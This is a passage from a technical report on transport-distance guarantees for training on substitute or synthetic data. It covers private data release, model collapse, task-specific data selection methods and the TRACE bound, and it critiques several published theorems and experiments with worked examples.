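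The slow rate comes from bounding the error for every Lipschitz function at once, including functions of all d coordinates. *Certified private data release for sparse Lipschitz functions* (Donhauser, Lokna and colleagues, 2024) bounds the error only for functions that depend on at most s coordinates. The error is measured as the largest W1 between the private and synthetic data over all sets of s coordinates. For fixed d and ε, it falls roughly like n^(−1/s), so with s = 3, halving it takes eight times as many records, whether there are ten coordinates or fifty. This guarantee covers a model that predicts a diagnosis from two measurements, because its loss depends on three coordinates including the diagnosis, but it does not cover a network that uses all fifty.

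The hospital cannot publish the measured distance, because it depends on the private records and could reveal something about them. Donhauser and colleagues therefore derive a certificate, an upper limit on the distance that is itself private and holds with a chosen probability. The certificate is the sum of the error from rounding the data to a grid, a high quantile of the error from the noise, and the remaining mismatch between the noisy counts and the synthetic data. Anyone who trains a model on the synthetic data can multiply the certificate by L to bound the change in performance. The algorithm with the proven rate takes time exponential in d, so practical use depends on faster approximations.

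### Replacing real data again and again

Synthetic data may later train the next generator, whose output trains another. If Q_t is the data distribution after t rounds and Q₀ = P₀, the triangle inequality gives

W1(P₀,Q_T) ≤ W1(Q₀,Q₁) + W1(Q₁,Q₂) + … + W1(Q_{T−1},Q_T).

Ten rounds with a distance of 0.02 each can therefore add up to 0.2, although errors in different directions may partly cancel. Keeping a fixed share α of real data in every round prevents unlimited growth. If each generator's output is within e of its training data, then

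W1(P₀,Q_t) ≤ (1 − α) · [W1(P₀,Q_{t−1}) + e].

This bound never exceeds (1 − α)e/α. With 20% real data and e = 0.02, the limit is 0.08, however many rounds there are.

Model collapse is the loss of variety that can result from such loops. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) study it in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, using a generator that fits a normal distribution to its training data and draws new examples from the fit. The variance shrinks to zero if each generation of data replaces the previous one, but most of it survives if each generation is added to all earlier data. In that case, with 100 examples per generation, the expected variance settles at 98% of the original.

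Developers often filter generated data to keep the best examples, and Qiao and colleagues prove that biased filtering can undo the protection that accumulating data provides. In their model, the filter keeps a fixed share of each generation, the examples closest to a preferred point u. The mean still moves to u and the variance falls to zero. The original data stay in the pool, but after t generations they make up only 1/(t + 1) of it. The squared Wasserstein-2 distance from the original distribution approaches the squared distance from the original mean to u, plus the original variance. If both terms are 1, the Wasserstein-2 distance approaches √2.

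The variance falls at least as fast as a multiple of t^(−ψ), where t is the number of generations. A stricter filter can raise ψ. With ψ = 0.5, the bound falls by a factor of ten when the number of generations grows a hundredfold. The proof assumes normal distributions and a process that starts and stays near u.

A separate theorem bounds the loss of a model trained on the filtered data. The bound is the model's loss on those data, plus a multiple of the Wasserstein distance, plus a term for labels that change too fast. The theorem adapts LAVA's bound but needs a stronger condition on labels, as the example with switched labels showed.

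The filter in the proof represents a hospital that judges synthetic images by its own few, unrepresentative examples. To test this case, Qiao and colleagues divided real images among ten parties with very different mixtures of classes. In each generation they produced four times as many images as needed and kept a quarter. The table shows the results for small photographs from CIFAR-10 after ten generations. FID compares the means and covariances of image features, with lower values meaning closer to real images, and recall measures how much of the real variety remains:

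| Selection method | FID | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 106 | 0.48 |
| Closest to the centre of local data | 116 | 0.35 |
| Matching the covariance of local data | 115 | 0.47 |
| Shared barycentre | 85 | 0.57 |
| Separate comparison with each party | 71 | 0.58 |

Selecting with local data was worse than random selection here, but better on photographs of faces. The researchers suggest that faces are so similar in structure that even a biased reference preserves their basic features.

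The shared barycentre is a reference distribution that the parties compute together without exchanging raw images, but it can differ greatly from their pooled data. If all of one hospital's data lie at 0 and all of another's lie at 1, the barycentre lies at 0.5, where neither has any data, and its W1 distance from the pooled data is 0.5. The best method in the table avoids this problem by scoring each synthetic image separately for every party, then selecting a set that serves all of them. Neither method guarantees differential privacy unless the parties add noise.

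### Pre-training over many tasks

A language model can often perform a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. Its pre-training data then substitute for data from a collection of later tasks. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models*, treat each task as a distribution of input-label pairs and compare two distributions of tasks. Turning one distribution into the other means moving probability mass between tasks. Each move is weighted by the W1 distance between the two tasks, and the smallest possible total is the distance between the two collections.

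Computing an ordinary W1 on data pooled from all tasks could miss important differences. Suppose all the examples in a pre-training task share one label, which is 0 in half the tasks and 1 in the other half. In the later tasks, each example is labeled 0 or 1 with equal probability. The pooled data have the same distribution in both cases, so W1 is 0, but a model that copies the labels in its prompt is always right in pre-training and wrong half the time later. If the distance between labels 0 and 1 is 1, the distance between the two distributions of tasks is 0.5, because turning a one-label task into a mixed one changes half its labels.

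For a fixed model, the difference in expected loss between the two collections is at most C times this distance, where

C = L_ℓ · (L_f + √2 · max(1, L_f)).

L_ℓ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss, and L_f is the Lipschitz constant of the model's prediction with respect to both the query and the distribution of examples in the prompt. If L_ℓ = 1 and L_f = 2, C is about 4.8, so at a distance of 0.05 the gap is at most about 0.24.

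Another theorem covers the trained model, provided that it minimises the pre-training loss and every model in the class has the same Lipschitz constants. Let T be the number of pre-training tasks, N the number of examples per task and k the number of examples in the later prompt. The training gap is at most 2C times the distance between the collections, plus a constant times

T^(−1/s) + N^(−1/d) + k^(−1/d) + 1/N.

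d is the total number of input and label coordinates, and s measures how varied the tasks are. Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer with bounded inputs and fixed weights has a finite L_f if it ignores the order of the examples. They do not estimate L_f, and the transformers that Newhouse and colleagues trained suggest that provable constants can be enormous.

The formula also suggests how many tasks to spread a fixed number of examples across. With s = 3, d = 6 and a billion examples, the first two terms are equal, at 0.1 each, when there are about 1,000 tasks with a million examples each. More pre-training cannot reduce the prompt term, which is 0.5 for a prompt with 64 examples. The experiments compared two kinds of transformer on artificial functions, such as linear regression and decision trees, and did not test the bound on a change of tasks.

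## Choosing substitute data for a known task

Task-agnostic selection guards against every Lipschitz loss, but a hospital that already knows its task can ignore the losses it won't use. The two hospitals in the section on stacked models have scans that differ only by 5 units of brightness, so W1(P,Q) is 5 and the fixed-model bound is 10. But if neither the labels nor any of the models for the task depend on brightness, the performance gap is zero for every model, and the training gap is also zero.

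### A distance restricted to one task

Vayer and Gribonval describe a distance narrower than W1, which considers only the losses that the task can produce:

T(P,Q) = the largest value of |R_P(h) − R_Q(h)| over all models h in the class.

If every model's loss has a Lipschitz constant of at most L, then T is at most L · W1, by the fixed-model bound. In the brightness example, T is zero. The training gap is at most 2T, because each of the two fixed-model gaps in the comparison of losses is at most T.

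A variant of T compares the difference in expected loss between two models under P with the same difference under Q. It is the largest value of [R_P(h) − R_P(h′)] − [R_Q(h) − R_Q(h′)] over all pairs of models. It also bounds the training gap and is never larger than 2T. For example, suppose the loss is squared error, and P and Q differ only because random noise in the substitute labels raises every model's expected loss by 0.3. Then 2T is 0.6, but the variant is zero, which is correct because the noise does not change which model is best.

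Vayer and Gribonval also prove a bound for squared error that holds even if errors are unbounded. If a model's absolute error has Lipschitz constant L, its root-mean-square error changes by at most L times the Wasserstein-2 distance between P and Q. For example, if L is 1, the distance is 0.1 and the root-mean-square error on Q is 0.4, then the root-mean-square error on P is at most 0.5. The mean squared error is then 0.16 on Q and at most 0.25 on P.

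Estimating T requires labelled target data, and developers often have only a small query set. With eight examples and a loss between 0 and 1, the standard error of a single model's average loss can be as high as 0.18. A flexible model class increases the error in estimating T, because it may contain a model that is right on all eight examples and wrong almost everywhere else. The estimate of T could then be close to 1 even if P and Q were identical.

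The result may also not hold for another task. If a later task depends on brightness, its gap can be the full 10, even though T was zero for the first task.

Practical methods therefore don't calculate T. They select data by ordinary transport distances to the query set, often using features that reflect the task.

### Selecting data for a pre-trained model

The data most similar to a task are not always what a pre-trained model most needs. *Get More for Less* (Kang, Just and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model pre-trained on data that were 99% about cats and 1% about dogs, and a task with equal shares of each. Data selected to match the task would be half about cats, which the model already knows well.

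Their method, GOT-D, treats light fine-tuning as training on a mixture, with a small share λ of selected data and the rest pre-training data. The reason is that the gradient of the pre-training loss is zero at its minimum, so a first step on the selected data has the same direction as a step on the mixture. If cats and dogs are a distance of 1 apart and λ is 0.1, the results are:

| Selected data | Dogs in the mixture | W1 from the mixture to the task |
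|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.490 |
| Half dogs | 5.9% | 0.441 |
| All dogs | 10.9% | 0.391 |

Selecting only dogs reduces the distance about twice as much as matching the task. GOT-D finds such examples in four steps:

1. Use the candidate pool to represent the pre-training data, which are often secret.
2. Solve the transport problem between the pool and the query set.
3. From the dual solution, calculate, as LAVA does, how fast the distance would change if each candidate had slightly more mass.
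4. Select the candidates for which the distance would fall fastest.

A single transport problem gives the gradients for every candidate, so GOT-D can rank millions of examples within an hour on one graphics processor. But the gradients describe only the effect of small changes to the mixture, and the theorem behind GOT-D assumes that λ is small. If λ were 0.9, selecting only dogs would give a mixture with 90.1% dogs, at a distance of 0.401 from the task, while an even selection would give a mixture at a distance of 0.049. The theorem's bound also includes the model's loss on the mixture, which can itself depend on the selection.

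Kang and colleagues used GOT-D to make the language model GPT-2 less toxic, with 2,500 harmless texts as the query set. After fine-tuning on 20,000 selected texts, the probability that GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation of a toxic prompt in 25 attempts fell from 0.67 to 0.28. With randomly selected texts, it fell only to 0.58. Average accuracy on eight other tasks fell from 42.2% to 40.8%. In a test on eight text-classification tasks, the gains were small. BERT's average F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, was 82.7 without extra data, 83.8 with GOT-D and 83.1 with the best competing method.

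### Diversity and near-duplicates

A selection that stays too close to a few query examples may contain little variety. Liu, Karbasi and Rekatsinas (2024), in *TSDS*, addressed this by adding a penalty to the transport problem. Each query example distributes an equal share of mass among the candidates, and the method minimises

(α/C) · transport cost + (1 − α) · G.

G measures how far the plan is from spreading the mass evenly over the whole pool, C is a scaling constant, and α sets the balance between closeness and diversity. If G is the largest deviation for any query-candidate pair, the best plan divides each query example's mass equally among its K nearest candidates. K depends on how much farther away the K-th nearest candidate is than each closer one. These differences are summed for each query example, and K is the largest number for which the average sum over the query examples is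 below (1 − α)C/α.

Suppose there is one query example, the candidates are at distances 1, 2, 3 and so on from it, and C is 5. With α = 0.5 the limit is 5, so K is 3 and the average distance is 2. With α = 0.2 the limit is 20, so K is 6 and the average distance is 3.5. The second selection is farther from the query set, but it may be closer to the task if the task is more varied than the query set.

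Near-duplicates undermine this approach, because a text with many copies in the pool gets many shares. TSDS therefore estimates the density of the pool around each candidate and divides the candidate's share by it. In one example, a query has five near neighbours, three of which form a cluster. Equal shares would give the cluster 60% of the mass. If the density is 1.5 in the cluster and 1 elsewhere, each clustered candidate counts as two-thirds of an example, and the cluster gets 50%. TSDS then draws the training data at random in proportion to these adjusted shares. When Liu and colleagues duplicated 1% of the pool up to 1,000 times, TSDS's performance held steady, while competing methods lost about 2 points of F1.

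TSDS was also tested on instruction tuning, which trains a language model on pairs of instructions and responses. Llama-2-7B scored 55.4 on questions in many languages after training on the 1% of a 270,000-example pool that TSDS selected, compared with 47.8 for a random 1% and 52.7 for the whole pool. But on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Mistral-7B scored 62.4 before fine-tuning and 60.5 after training on the TSDS selection. No other selection beat the original model either. A comparison of selection methods should therefore include the model without fine-tuning.

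### Gradients as features

For instruction tuning, TSDS measures distances between gradients, an idea from an earlier method called LESS. If a model takes a small training step of size η on a candidate, its loss on a query example changes by about −η times the dot product of the two examples' gradients. Training on a candidate whose gradient points the same way as the query's is therefore likely to reduce that loss. Gradients can also leave out irrelevant differences. In the brightness example, no model uses brightness, so changing it doesn't affect the gradients, and the gradient distance between P and Q is zero.

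However, a gradient distance does not generally bound the fixed-model gap. Suppose a model predicts 0 for every example and the loss is absolute error. Labels of 0.1 and 10 give the same gradient with respect to the prediction but losses of 0.1 and 10. The loss therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant with respect to the gradient.

The argument that bounds the change in parameters gives better support for gradient distances. If the loss is μ-strongly convex, the best parameters for P and Q differ by at most 1/μ times the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of gradients at θ_P. But θ_P is unknown before training on target data, so practical methods use gradients from partly trained models. They usually rescale these gradients to length 1, which discards their size. Such distances can help rank data but do not give a guarantee.

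A few gradient components may also vary so much that they dominate the distance. Feng, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *TAROT*, corrected for this:

1. Compute gradients with a model trained on the pool, and compress them with a random projection.
2. Transform the gradients so that their components are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1.
3. Rescale each gradient to length 1, and use the Euclidean distance.
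4. Select the nearest candidate to each target example, then the second nearest, and so on.

TAROT can also determine how much data to select. It splits the target examples into ten parts, uses one part to select candidates in rounds, and measures the transport distance from the selection to the other nine parts after each round. It stops when the distance rises. If the distances after four rounds were 0.40, 0.33, 0.31 and 0.34, it would keep the candidates from the first three rounds. It repeats this for every part and combines the selections.

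In one experiment, the task was to label every pixel of real street photographs, and the pool was 24,966 images from the video game GTA5. Using the whole pool lowered the score, a measure of overlap between predicted and true regions, from 58.98 to 58.21. TAROT's best result came from the 24% of the pool that its stopping rule selected.

For instruction tuning, the rule selected far less. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 68.9 on a set of difficult reasoning problems when trained on 0.13% of the pool, compared with 63.8 when trained on the whole pool. But Llama-3.1-8B scored 63.6 with the 0.21% that the rule selected and 65.0 with 5%. The amount of data with the smallest transport distance isn't always the best amount, because larger samples also reduce the error from training on finite data. Feng and colleagues warn that TAROT may overfit when the target set is small or very specific.

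### Predictions that lead to decisions

Sometimes a prediction matters only for the decision that follows from it. Suppose a hospital predicts how much two patients would benefit from a scan and offers the next appointment to the one with the higher prediction. The true benefits are 5 and 4. Predictions of 9 and 4 lead to the right choice, even though the first is far off. Predictions of 4.4 and 4.5 are closer overall, but they lead the hospital to choose the second patient. The benefit lost by choosing wrongly, here 1 unit, is called regret.

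A distance based on features and labels can miss this. In an example from Rodriguez-Diaz, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *What is the Right Notion of Distance between Predict-then-Optimize Tasks?*, two substitute datasets are equally far from the target data. Training on one gives zero regret on the target, while training on the other gives a regret of about 4. Their distance, OTD³, therefore adds a third term to the cost of moving one example to another:

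α_X · |x − x′| + α_Y · |y − y′| + α_W · |v − v′|.

Here v is the value of the best decision for the first example's true label, v′ is the corresponding value for the second example, and the three weights depend on the task.

They also derive a bound on regret from this distance, with a term analogous to the joint error. The bound requires that the value of a decision change at a limited rate as the predictions change. Choosing between the two patients breaks this condition, because changing the predictions from 4.01 and 4 to 4 and 4.01 switches the choice and lowers the benefit by 1. The condition can hold for decisions that change gradually, such as how much stock to order.

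Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues tested OTD³ on a shortest-path problem using maps from a video game. They pre-trained models on 30 substitute datasets and measured how much each reduced regret on the target. With 30 or more target examples, the distance predicted this benefit better when it included decisions. Tuning the weights in the distance strengthened the correlation further, but they chose those weights using the same results they used to measure the correlation. In a stock-ordering task, the labels almost determined the decisions, so including decisions added little.

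### Which part of a selection method matters?

Published methods differ in their features, selection rules, candidate pools and amounts of data, so it is hard to tell why one beats another. Nayak and colleagues varied the features and the selection rule separately. They used about 198,000 instruction-response pairs from a collection called Tulu V2 as the pool and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B for five tasks:

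| Task | Subject | Query examples | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | Difficult reasoning problems | 81 | 6,511 |
| Codex | Programming | 16 | 148 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 8 | 1,319 |
| TyDiQA | Questions in nine languages | 9 | 5,077 |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic and professional knowledge | 70 | 12,032 |

The study compared three representations of the data. RDS+ averages the language model's internal features over a text, giving more weight to later words. EMBED takes features from a separate, smaller text encoder. LESS uses gradients from four stages of a short training run.

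The first experiment tested whether distance predicts performance. For each representation, Nayak and colleagues sorted the pool into ten groups by distance from the query set and trained a model on 500 examples from each. With LESS, loss on the query set rose consistently with distance for all five tasks. With RDS+ and EMBED, the relationship was weak, and in some cases the farthest group had the lowest loss.

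A lower query loss did not always mean a higher test score. In the closest group, EMBED beat LESS on four of the five tests despite a much higher query loss, possibly because query loss measures the probability of every word in a response, while the tests mostly check the final answer. The query examples also guided the selection, so a low loss on them may partly reflect overfitting.

The second experiment compared the representations at budgets of 500, 1,000, 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 examples. LESS had the lowest query loss at every budget. It also had the best test scores on BBH, TyDiQA and MMLU-Pro, while RDS+ was best on GSM8K. Random subsets did worse than selected ones at small budgets but often matched or beat many of them at larger budgets.

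The third experiment kept the LESS features and compared five selection rules:

- Round-robin takes each query example in turn and adds its nearest unused candidate.
- Doubly greedy selection scores each candidate by its similarity to the closest query example and takes the highest scores.
- The two TSDS rules share each query's mass among its neighbours, with or without the correction for near-duplicates.
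- Unbalanced optimal transport lets candidates receive unequal amounts of mass and takes those that receive the most.

Round-robin tended to score best at small budgets, while unbalanced transport and the corrected TSDS rule did better at large ones. Doubly greedy selection did poorly on three tasks, probably because it can neglect some query examples. Suppose one query has candidates with similarities of 0.90 and 0.88, and the best candidate for another has a similarity of 0.60. With a budget of two, doubly greedy selection picks both of the first query's candidates, while round-robin picks one for each query.

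Some of these patterns did not hold in other settings. Across four newer models, LESS distances still tracked query loss, but test scores were less predictable. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3 4B did better without fine-tuning. When the pool was 200,000 examples from Dolci Instruct, a newer collection, RDS+ and EMBED often matched or beat LESS on BBH, Codex and GSM8K, and no selection rule was consistently best.

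LESS also takes a lot of compute because it needs a gradient for every candidate. Using a much smaller model to select the data can reduce the compute needed. When Nayak and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on data selected by each of two 135-million-parameter models, the results matched or beat those from randomly selected data on all five tasks. But data selected by another small model did no better than random data on several tasks.

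### A missing Lipschitz constant

Nayak and colleagues support distance-based selection with two theorems. In the first, Q is the selected subset, P_m is the query set of m examples, and P is the test set:

R_P(h_Q) ≤ R_Q(h_Q) + W1(Q,P_m) + W1(P_m,P) + joint error + sampling error.

The theorem of Nayak and colleagues does not multiply the Wasserstein distances by a Lipschitz constant, L. Its proof adapts the bound of Redko and colleagues, who choose the distance so that L is 1. Nayak and colleagues do not state this condition, and the theorem is false without it.

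For example, let every label be 0, every selected input 0, and every query and test input 0.01. The models predict θx, with θ between 0 and 100, and the loss is absolute error. Every model has zero loss on the selected data, so training could return θ = 100, which has a loss of 1 on the test set. Suppose the pool also contains inputs at 0.01. Training on those would give θ = 0, which has zero loss on all the data, so the joint error is zero. With enough data to make the sampling error negligible, the theorem bounds the test loss at about 0.01. Restoring the factor L = 100 gives the correct bound of 1.

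If the same L holds for every subset, restoring it to the bound does not affect which subset is closest to the query set. But the size of the bound depends on L, so the theorem as written, which omits L, cannot be used to calculate expected performance.

The joint error is small only if some subset of the pool would train a model that does well on the selected, query and test data. If the pool lacks examples of a necessary skill, no selection rule can make up for it. But when the distance covers complete examples, including labels, and L is valid for it, the joint error is unnecessary. Applying the fixed-model bound twice gives

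R_P(h_Q) ≤ R_Q(h_Q) + L · W1(Q,P_m) + L · W1(P_m,P).

Selection cannot reduce the last term, the mismatch between the query set and the test set. Matching an unrepresentative query set can also lead to a worse subset. Suppose half the test examples are at 0 and half at 1, and the only query example is at 0. A subset entirely at 0 matches the query set, so the distances from subset to query set and from query set to test set add up to 0 + 0.5 = 0.5. A subset split evenly between 0 and 1 has a higher bound, 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, even though it matches the test set exactly.

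The theorem's sampling-error term is also large when the query set is small. With eight query examples and 90% confidence, that term alone exceeds 1.4, so the bound is vacuous for any loss between 0 and 1. The theorem doesn't cover cross-entropy, the loss used in the experiments, because it requires a loss that satisfies the triangle inequality.

### Why random selection can catch up

The second theorem compares a random subset, Q_rand, with the subset closest to the query set, Q_best. Both contain B examples from a pool with distribution Q_all. With probability at least 1 − 2δ,

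R_P(h_rand) − R_P(h_best) ≤ (KG/μ) · [c · D · B^(−1/d) + D · √(log(1/δ)/(2B)) + W1(Q_all,P_m) + W1(Q_best,P_m)],

where h_rand and h_best are the models trained on the two subsets, D is the largest distance between two examples, d is the number of dimensions, and c depends only on d. The factor KG/μ comes from the argument that follows the parameters, so the theorem requires a strongly convex loss, which language models do not have.

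The first two terms of the bound shrink as the budget B grows, and Nayak and colleagues conclude that the possible advantage of selection shrinks too. However, the bound never forces the advantage to zero, because the distance between the pool and the query set does not depend on B. The first term also shrinks slowly in high dimensions. With the 8,192 dimensions of the gradient features, it falls by only 0.04% between budgets of 500 and 10,000.

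A simple example suggests another reason why random selection catches up. Suppose 2,000 of the 200,000 examples in a pool match the query set exactly, and the rest are all a distance of 1 away:

| Budget | Distance of the best subset | Average distance of a random subset |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 200,000 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Random selection never improves here, but its disadvantage disappears because the relevant examples run out and the best subset has to include more and more irrelevant ones.

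A different last step in the proof would capture this effect. The proof bounds the difference in loss by (KG/μ) · W1(Q_rand,Q_best), then applies the triangle inequality through the query set. Applying it through the pool instead bounds that distance by W1(Q_rand,Q_all) + W1(Q_all,Q_best). The second term is at most D times the share of the pool left out, so it reaches zero when the subset is the whole pool. But a budget of 10,000 leaves out 95% of a pool of 198,000, so even this version does not explain why random subsets did so well in the experiments.

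### Choosing between the two approaches

Task-agnostic selection is safer when the later tasks are unknown or very different from one another. Task-specific selection is worth trying when there is one known task, the query set represents it well, and the pool is mostly irrelevant but still contains far more relevant examples than the budget allows.

The triangle inequality gives a way to compare the two approaches. If the same distance d applies to both, the distance from the selected data to the target is at most

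- W1(Q,P_m) + W1(P_m,P) for task-specific selection,
- W1(Q,P₀) + W1(P₀,P) for task-agnostic selection with reference distribution P₀.

For example, a selection might be 0.05 from a query set that is 0.30 from the target, while a task-agnostic selection is 0.10 from an archive that is 0.15 from the target. Their distances from the target are then at most 0.35 and 0.25, so the task-agnostic selection has the better guarantee, even though the other selection matches its reference more closely.

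The hospital can rarely measure the second distance in either sum accurately, so it should keep some labelled target examples out of the selection for testing. It can then train on task-specific, task-agnostic and random subsets of the same size, and use the test examples to compare the three resulting models with the original. A hospital with several known tasks can also combine their query sets. When Nayak and colleagues selected data for all five tasks together, the results for Llama 3.2 3B were close to those from separate selections. If the hospital has too few labelled examples to set any aside, it probably has too few to guide the selection reliably, and task-agnostic selection is the better default.

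## Deciding whether a computed bound is informative

Suppose a hospital will use a model only if its expected loss on the hospital's own scans is at most 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1. Developers trained the model on another hospital's scans, where its expected loss is 0.10. The loss has Lipschitz constant L = 4, and W1(P,Q) is 0.05. The fixed-model bound is 4 × 0.05 = 0.20, so the expected loss on the hospital's own scans is at most 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30.

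This result rules out losses above 0.30, so it isn't vacuous, but it doesn't settle the decision because the true loss could be above or below 0.25. To approve the model from the bound alone, the hospital would need L · W1 to be at most 0.15, which means a distance of at most 0.0375. It should calculate this limit before measuring anything. If two random halves of its own scans are 0.045 apart, even a perfect substitute would probably exceed that limit at the same sample size.

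The bound on the training gap is 2 × 4 × 0.05 = 0.4, but if the loss is never negative, the limit of 0.30 also applies to the training gap.

### Comparing the bound with a labelled test set

Radiologists could instead label some of the hospital's scans. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average loss on n independent examples differs from the expected loss by more than t with probability at most 2 · exp(−2nt²). Setting this probability to 5% gives

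t = √(log(40)/(2n)).

For 1,000 examples, the margin t is about 0.043. If the model's average loss on them is 0.12, its expected loss is between 0.077 and 0.163 with 95% confidence, and the hospital can approve the model.

The test could use far fewer labels. Only 47 examples give a margin of 0.2, the same as the bound, and 110 would be enough for approval if the average loss were 0.12. The test requires a random sample of target examples not used to train or choose the model, but no Lipschitz constant, transport distance or assumption about labels. Odunlami and colleagues likewise recommend rigorous testing on real data for models trained on synthetic data.

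The bound is still useful in four situations:

- The model doesn't exist yet. If the architecture guarantees that every model in the class has a loss with L at most 4, the hospital can calculate L · W1 before paying for training.
- The hospital has no target labels. It can then compare only inputs, so it must also assume that label probabilities change slowly with the input.
- There are many candidate datasets. Testing 50 models on the same 1,000 examples is cheap and raises the margin only to 0.062, but training 50 models may be expensive. Distances can help narrow the list first.
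- The data will serve later tasks. A labelled test covers one task, while W1 covers every loss with a known Lipschitz constant.

### Guarantee, ranking or alarm

People use the same number for three purposes, which need different evidence:

| Use | Question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Is the target loss below a set limit? | A proven L, an upper limit on W1, and labels in the distance or a good reason to leave them out |
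| Ranking | Which dataset or model is better? | Results for similar candidates in which better scores went with better performance |
| Alarm | Have the data changed enough to investigate? | The normal range of the score, and its values in past failures |

The bound is guaranteed only if every factor in it is an upper limit. A high quantile of gradient norms does not qualify, even if it has worked well before.

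Errors that affect all candidates equally don't change their ranking. If every estimate of W1 is twice the true distance, for example, the order is still correct. But even when the bounds are valid, the dataset with the lower bound can have the higher loss. Two datasets with bounds of 0.30 and 0.35 on the loss might have actual losses of 0.25 and 0.12.

An alarm doesn't need L. The hospital could compare each week's scans with a fixed reference sample and record the distances in weeks when nothing changed. If 5% of those distances exceed 0.46, an alarm at 0.46 should go off by chance in two or three weeks a year. The size of each sample should stay the same from week to week, so that sampling error affects every comparison similarly. An alarm based on scans alone would miss a change in how radiologists label them.

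### How TRACE explains a change in performance

TRACE, the method from Anjidani and colleagues, has been used for all three purposes. It concerns a hospital that replaces a model f, trained on its own scans, with a model f′, trained on scans from another hospital's new scanners. The new model must not do worse on the first hospital's patients. In this report's notation, their scans follow P and the new training data follow Q. By the triangle inequality, |R_P(f′) − R_P(f)| is at most the sum of four terms:

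- The generalization gap of f, which is the difference between its expected loss on P and its average loss on its training sample.
- The generalization gap of f′, defined in the same way for Q.
- The difference between the two models' average losses on their own training samples.
- The fixed-model gap of f′ between P and Q, which the paper bounds by L_f′ · W1(P_X,Q_X).

The third term combines a change of data with a change of model, so Anjidani and colleagues split it. They bound the effect of the data by L_f times the distance between the two samples, plus an allowance for random labels. They bound the effect of the model by the average distance between the outputs of f and f′ on the same inputs from Q, times the Lipschitz constant of the loss with respect to those outputs. A large generalization gap suggests overfitting, a large output difference suggests unstable retraining, and a large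 distance between the samples suggests the new data are too different.

Computing the terms involves comparing training and validation losses, estimating L with the gradient quantiles described earlier, and estimating W1 with the debiased Sinkhorn divergence, also described earlier. Both estimates can be too low, and the theorem applies only if the gradient quantiles happen to be upper bounds on L.

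The published totals also leave out the allowances for sampling error. In the experiments on artificial data, each total is the sum of the gaps, the output difference and the shift term. With two classes and 1,000 examples, one total is 1.73, and the allowance for random labels alone would add about 1.9 at 95% confidence. The paper also underestimates this allowance, because it assumes that cross-entropy can't exceed 10 + log C for C classes when every logit lies between −10 and 10. If the correct class has a logit of −10 and another class has 10, the loss is at least 20.

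The proof also has a gap. The loss is Lipschitz in the input for any fixed label, and Anjidani and colleagues conclude that the loss averaged over labels is too. This doesn't follow, because label probabilities can jump as the input changes, as in the two-point example in the section on labels.

The bound for a retrained encoder avoids this problem, and it also works for whole models. With cross-entropy loss,

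|R_P(f′) − R_P(f)| ≤ √2 · E_P‖f′(x) − f(x)‖.

This bound needs no assumption about label probabilities, and the hospital can estimate it from unlabelled scans. The hospital would need the same scans to estimate W1, the distance between the datasets, so once both models exist, it doesn't need to compute W1.

### What the TRACE experiments support

Anjidani and colleagues shifted the data in two artificial classification problems by varying amounts. The rank correlation between their score and the size of the change in loss was 0.984 on one problem and 0.818 on the other. Part of this correlation comes from the design, since larger shifts raised both quantities. The totals were very loose bounds. In seven runs reported in detail, they were 34 to 131 times the actual change, and two totals exceeded 20, which is about the largest loss possible with two classes.

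A second experiment started with a classifier trained on photographs and fine-tuned it on paintings, adding 50 labelled paintings in each of five rounds. One policy chose paintings to minimise a transport distance from the photographs, and the other minimised MMD. The table shows the TRACE score and the change in error rate on photographs, in percentage points:

| Labelled paintings | Transport: score | Transport: change | MMD: score | MMD: change |
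|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 42.7 | 5.82 | 39.7 | 3.35 |
| 100 | 49.1 | 8.71 | 51.1 | 3.69 |
| 150 | 47.2 | 6.76 | 65.9 | 2.21 |
| 200 | 45.6 | 5.71 | 65.5 | 4.40 |
| 250 | 44.8 | 5.11 | 79.9 | 4.48 |

Anjidani and colleagues conclude that the MMD policy made the model unstable and harmed its performance on photographs, while the transport policy led to consistent gains, but this conflicts with their own figures. The change in error was smaller with the MMD policy in every round, and with the transport policy it rose before it fell. They publish only the size of each change, not its direction, but describe it as a degradation. If so, the policy with the lower score was the worse one in four of the five rounds.

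The reported ratios of the bound to the actual change, between 5.6 and 29.8, don't measure how tight the bound is, because they divide the ranking score by percentage points of error. The bound was vacuous in every round, because the average output difference was at least 27.8, while cross-entropy cannot exceed 26.9 with these logit limits, even for 1,000 classes.

The third experiment tested whether the score can identify harmful updates. The original model was trained on photographs, and the 20 candidate replacements were fine-tuned on sketches. An update counted as harmful if it raised the loss on photographs by more than a threshold. The score was the output difference plus L_f′ times the distance between datasets, and the baseline used only the model's confidence in its predictions.

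| Threshold | AUROC of TRACE | AUROC of the confidence baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.13 | 1.000 | 0.980 |
| 0.23 | 0.984 | 0.984 |

At the threshold of 0.13, 11 candidates were harmful and 9 were not, which gives 99 pairs of one harmful and one harmless update. AUROC is the share of these pairs ranked in the right order, so the baseline misranked two pairs and TRACE misranked none. The rank correlation with harm was 0.944 for TRACE and −0.874 for the baseline. A negative correlation is just as useful once its direction is known, so the fair comparison is between the absolute values, 0.944 and 0.874.

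The distance between datasets was nearly the same for all 20 candidates, so the ranking came almost entirely from the output difference. The experiment therefore provides good evidence for comparing models' outputs, though from only one pair of image types, and very little evidence about the Wasserstein distance.

A hospital that trained the old model probably still has labelled scans from its own patients, and the full TRACE calculation requires some of these for validation. The hospital can run both models on these scans and measure the change in loss directly. If losses lie between 0 and 1, a sample of 1,000 scans gives the difference in loss between the two models to within about 0.086.

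### Checking the ridge regression example

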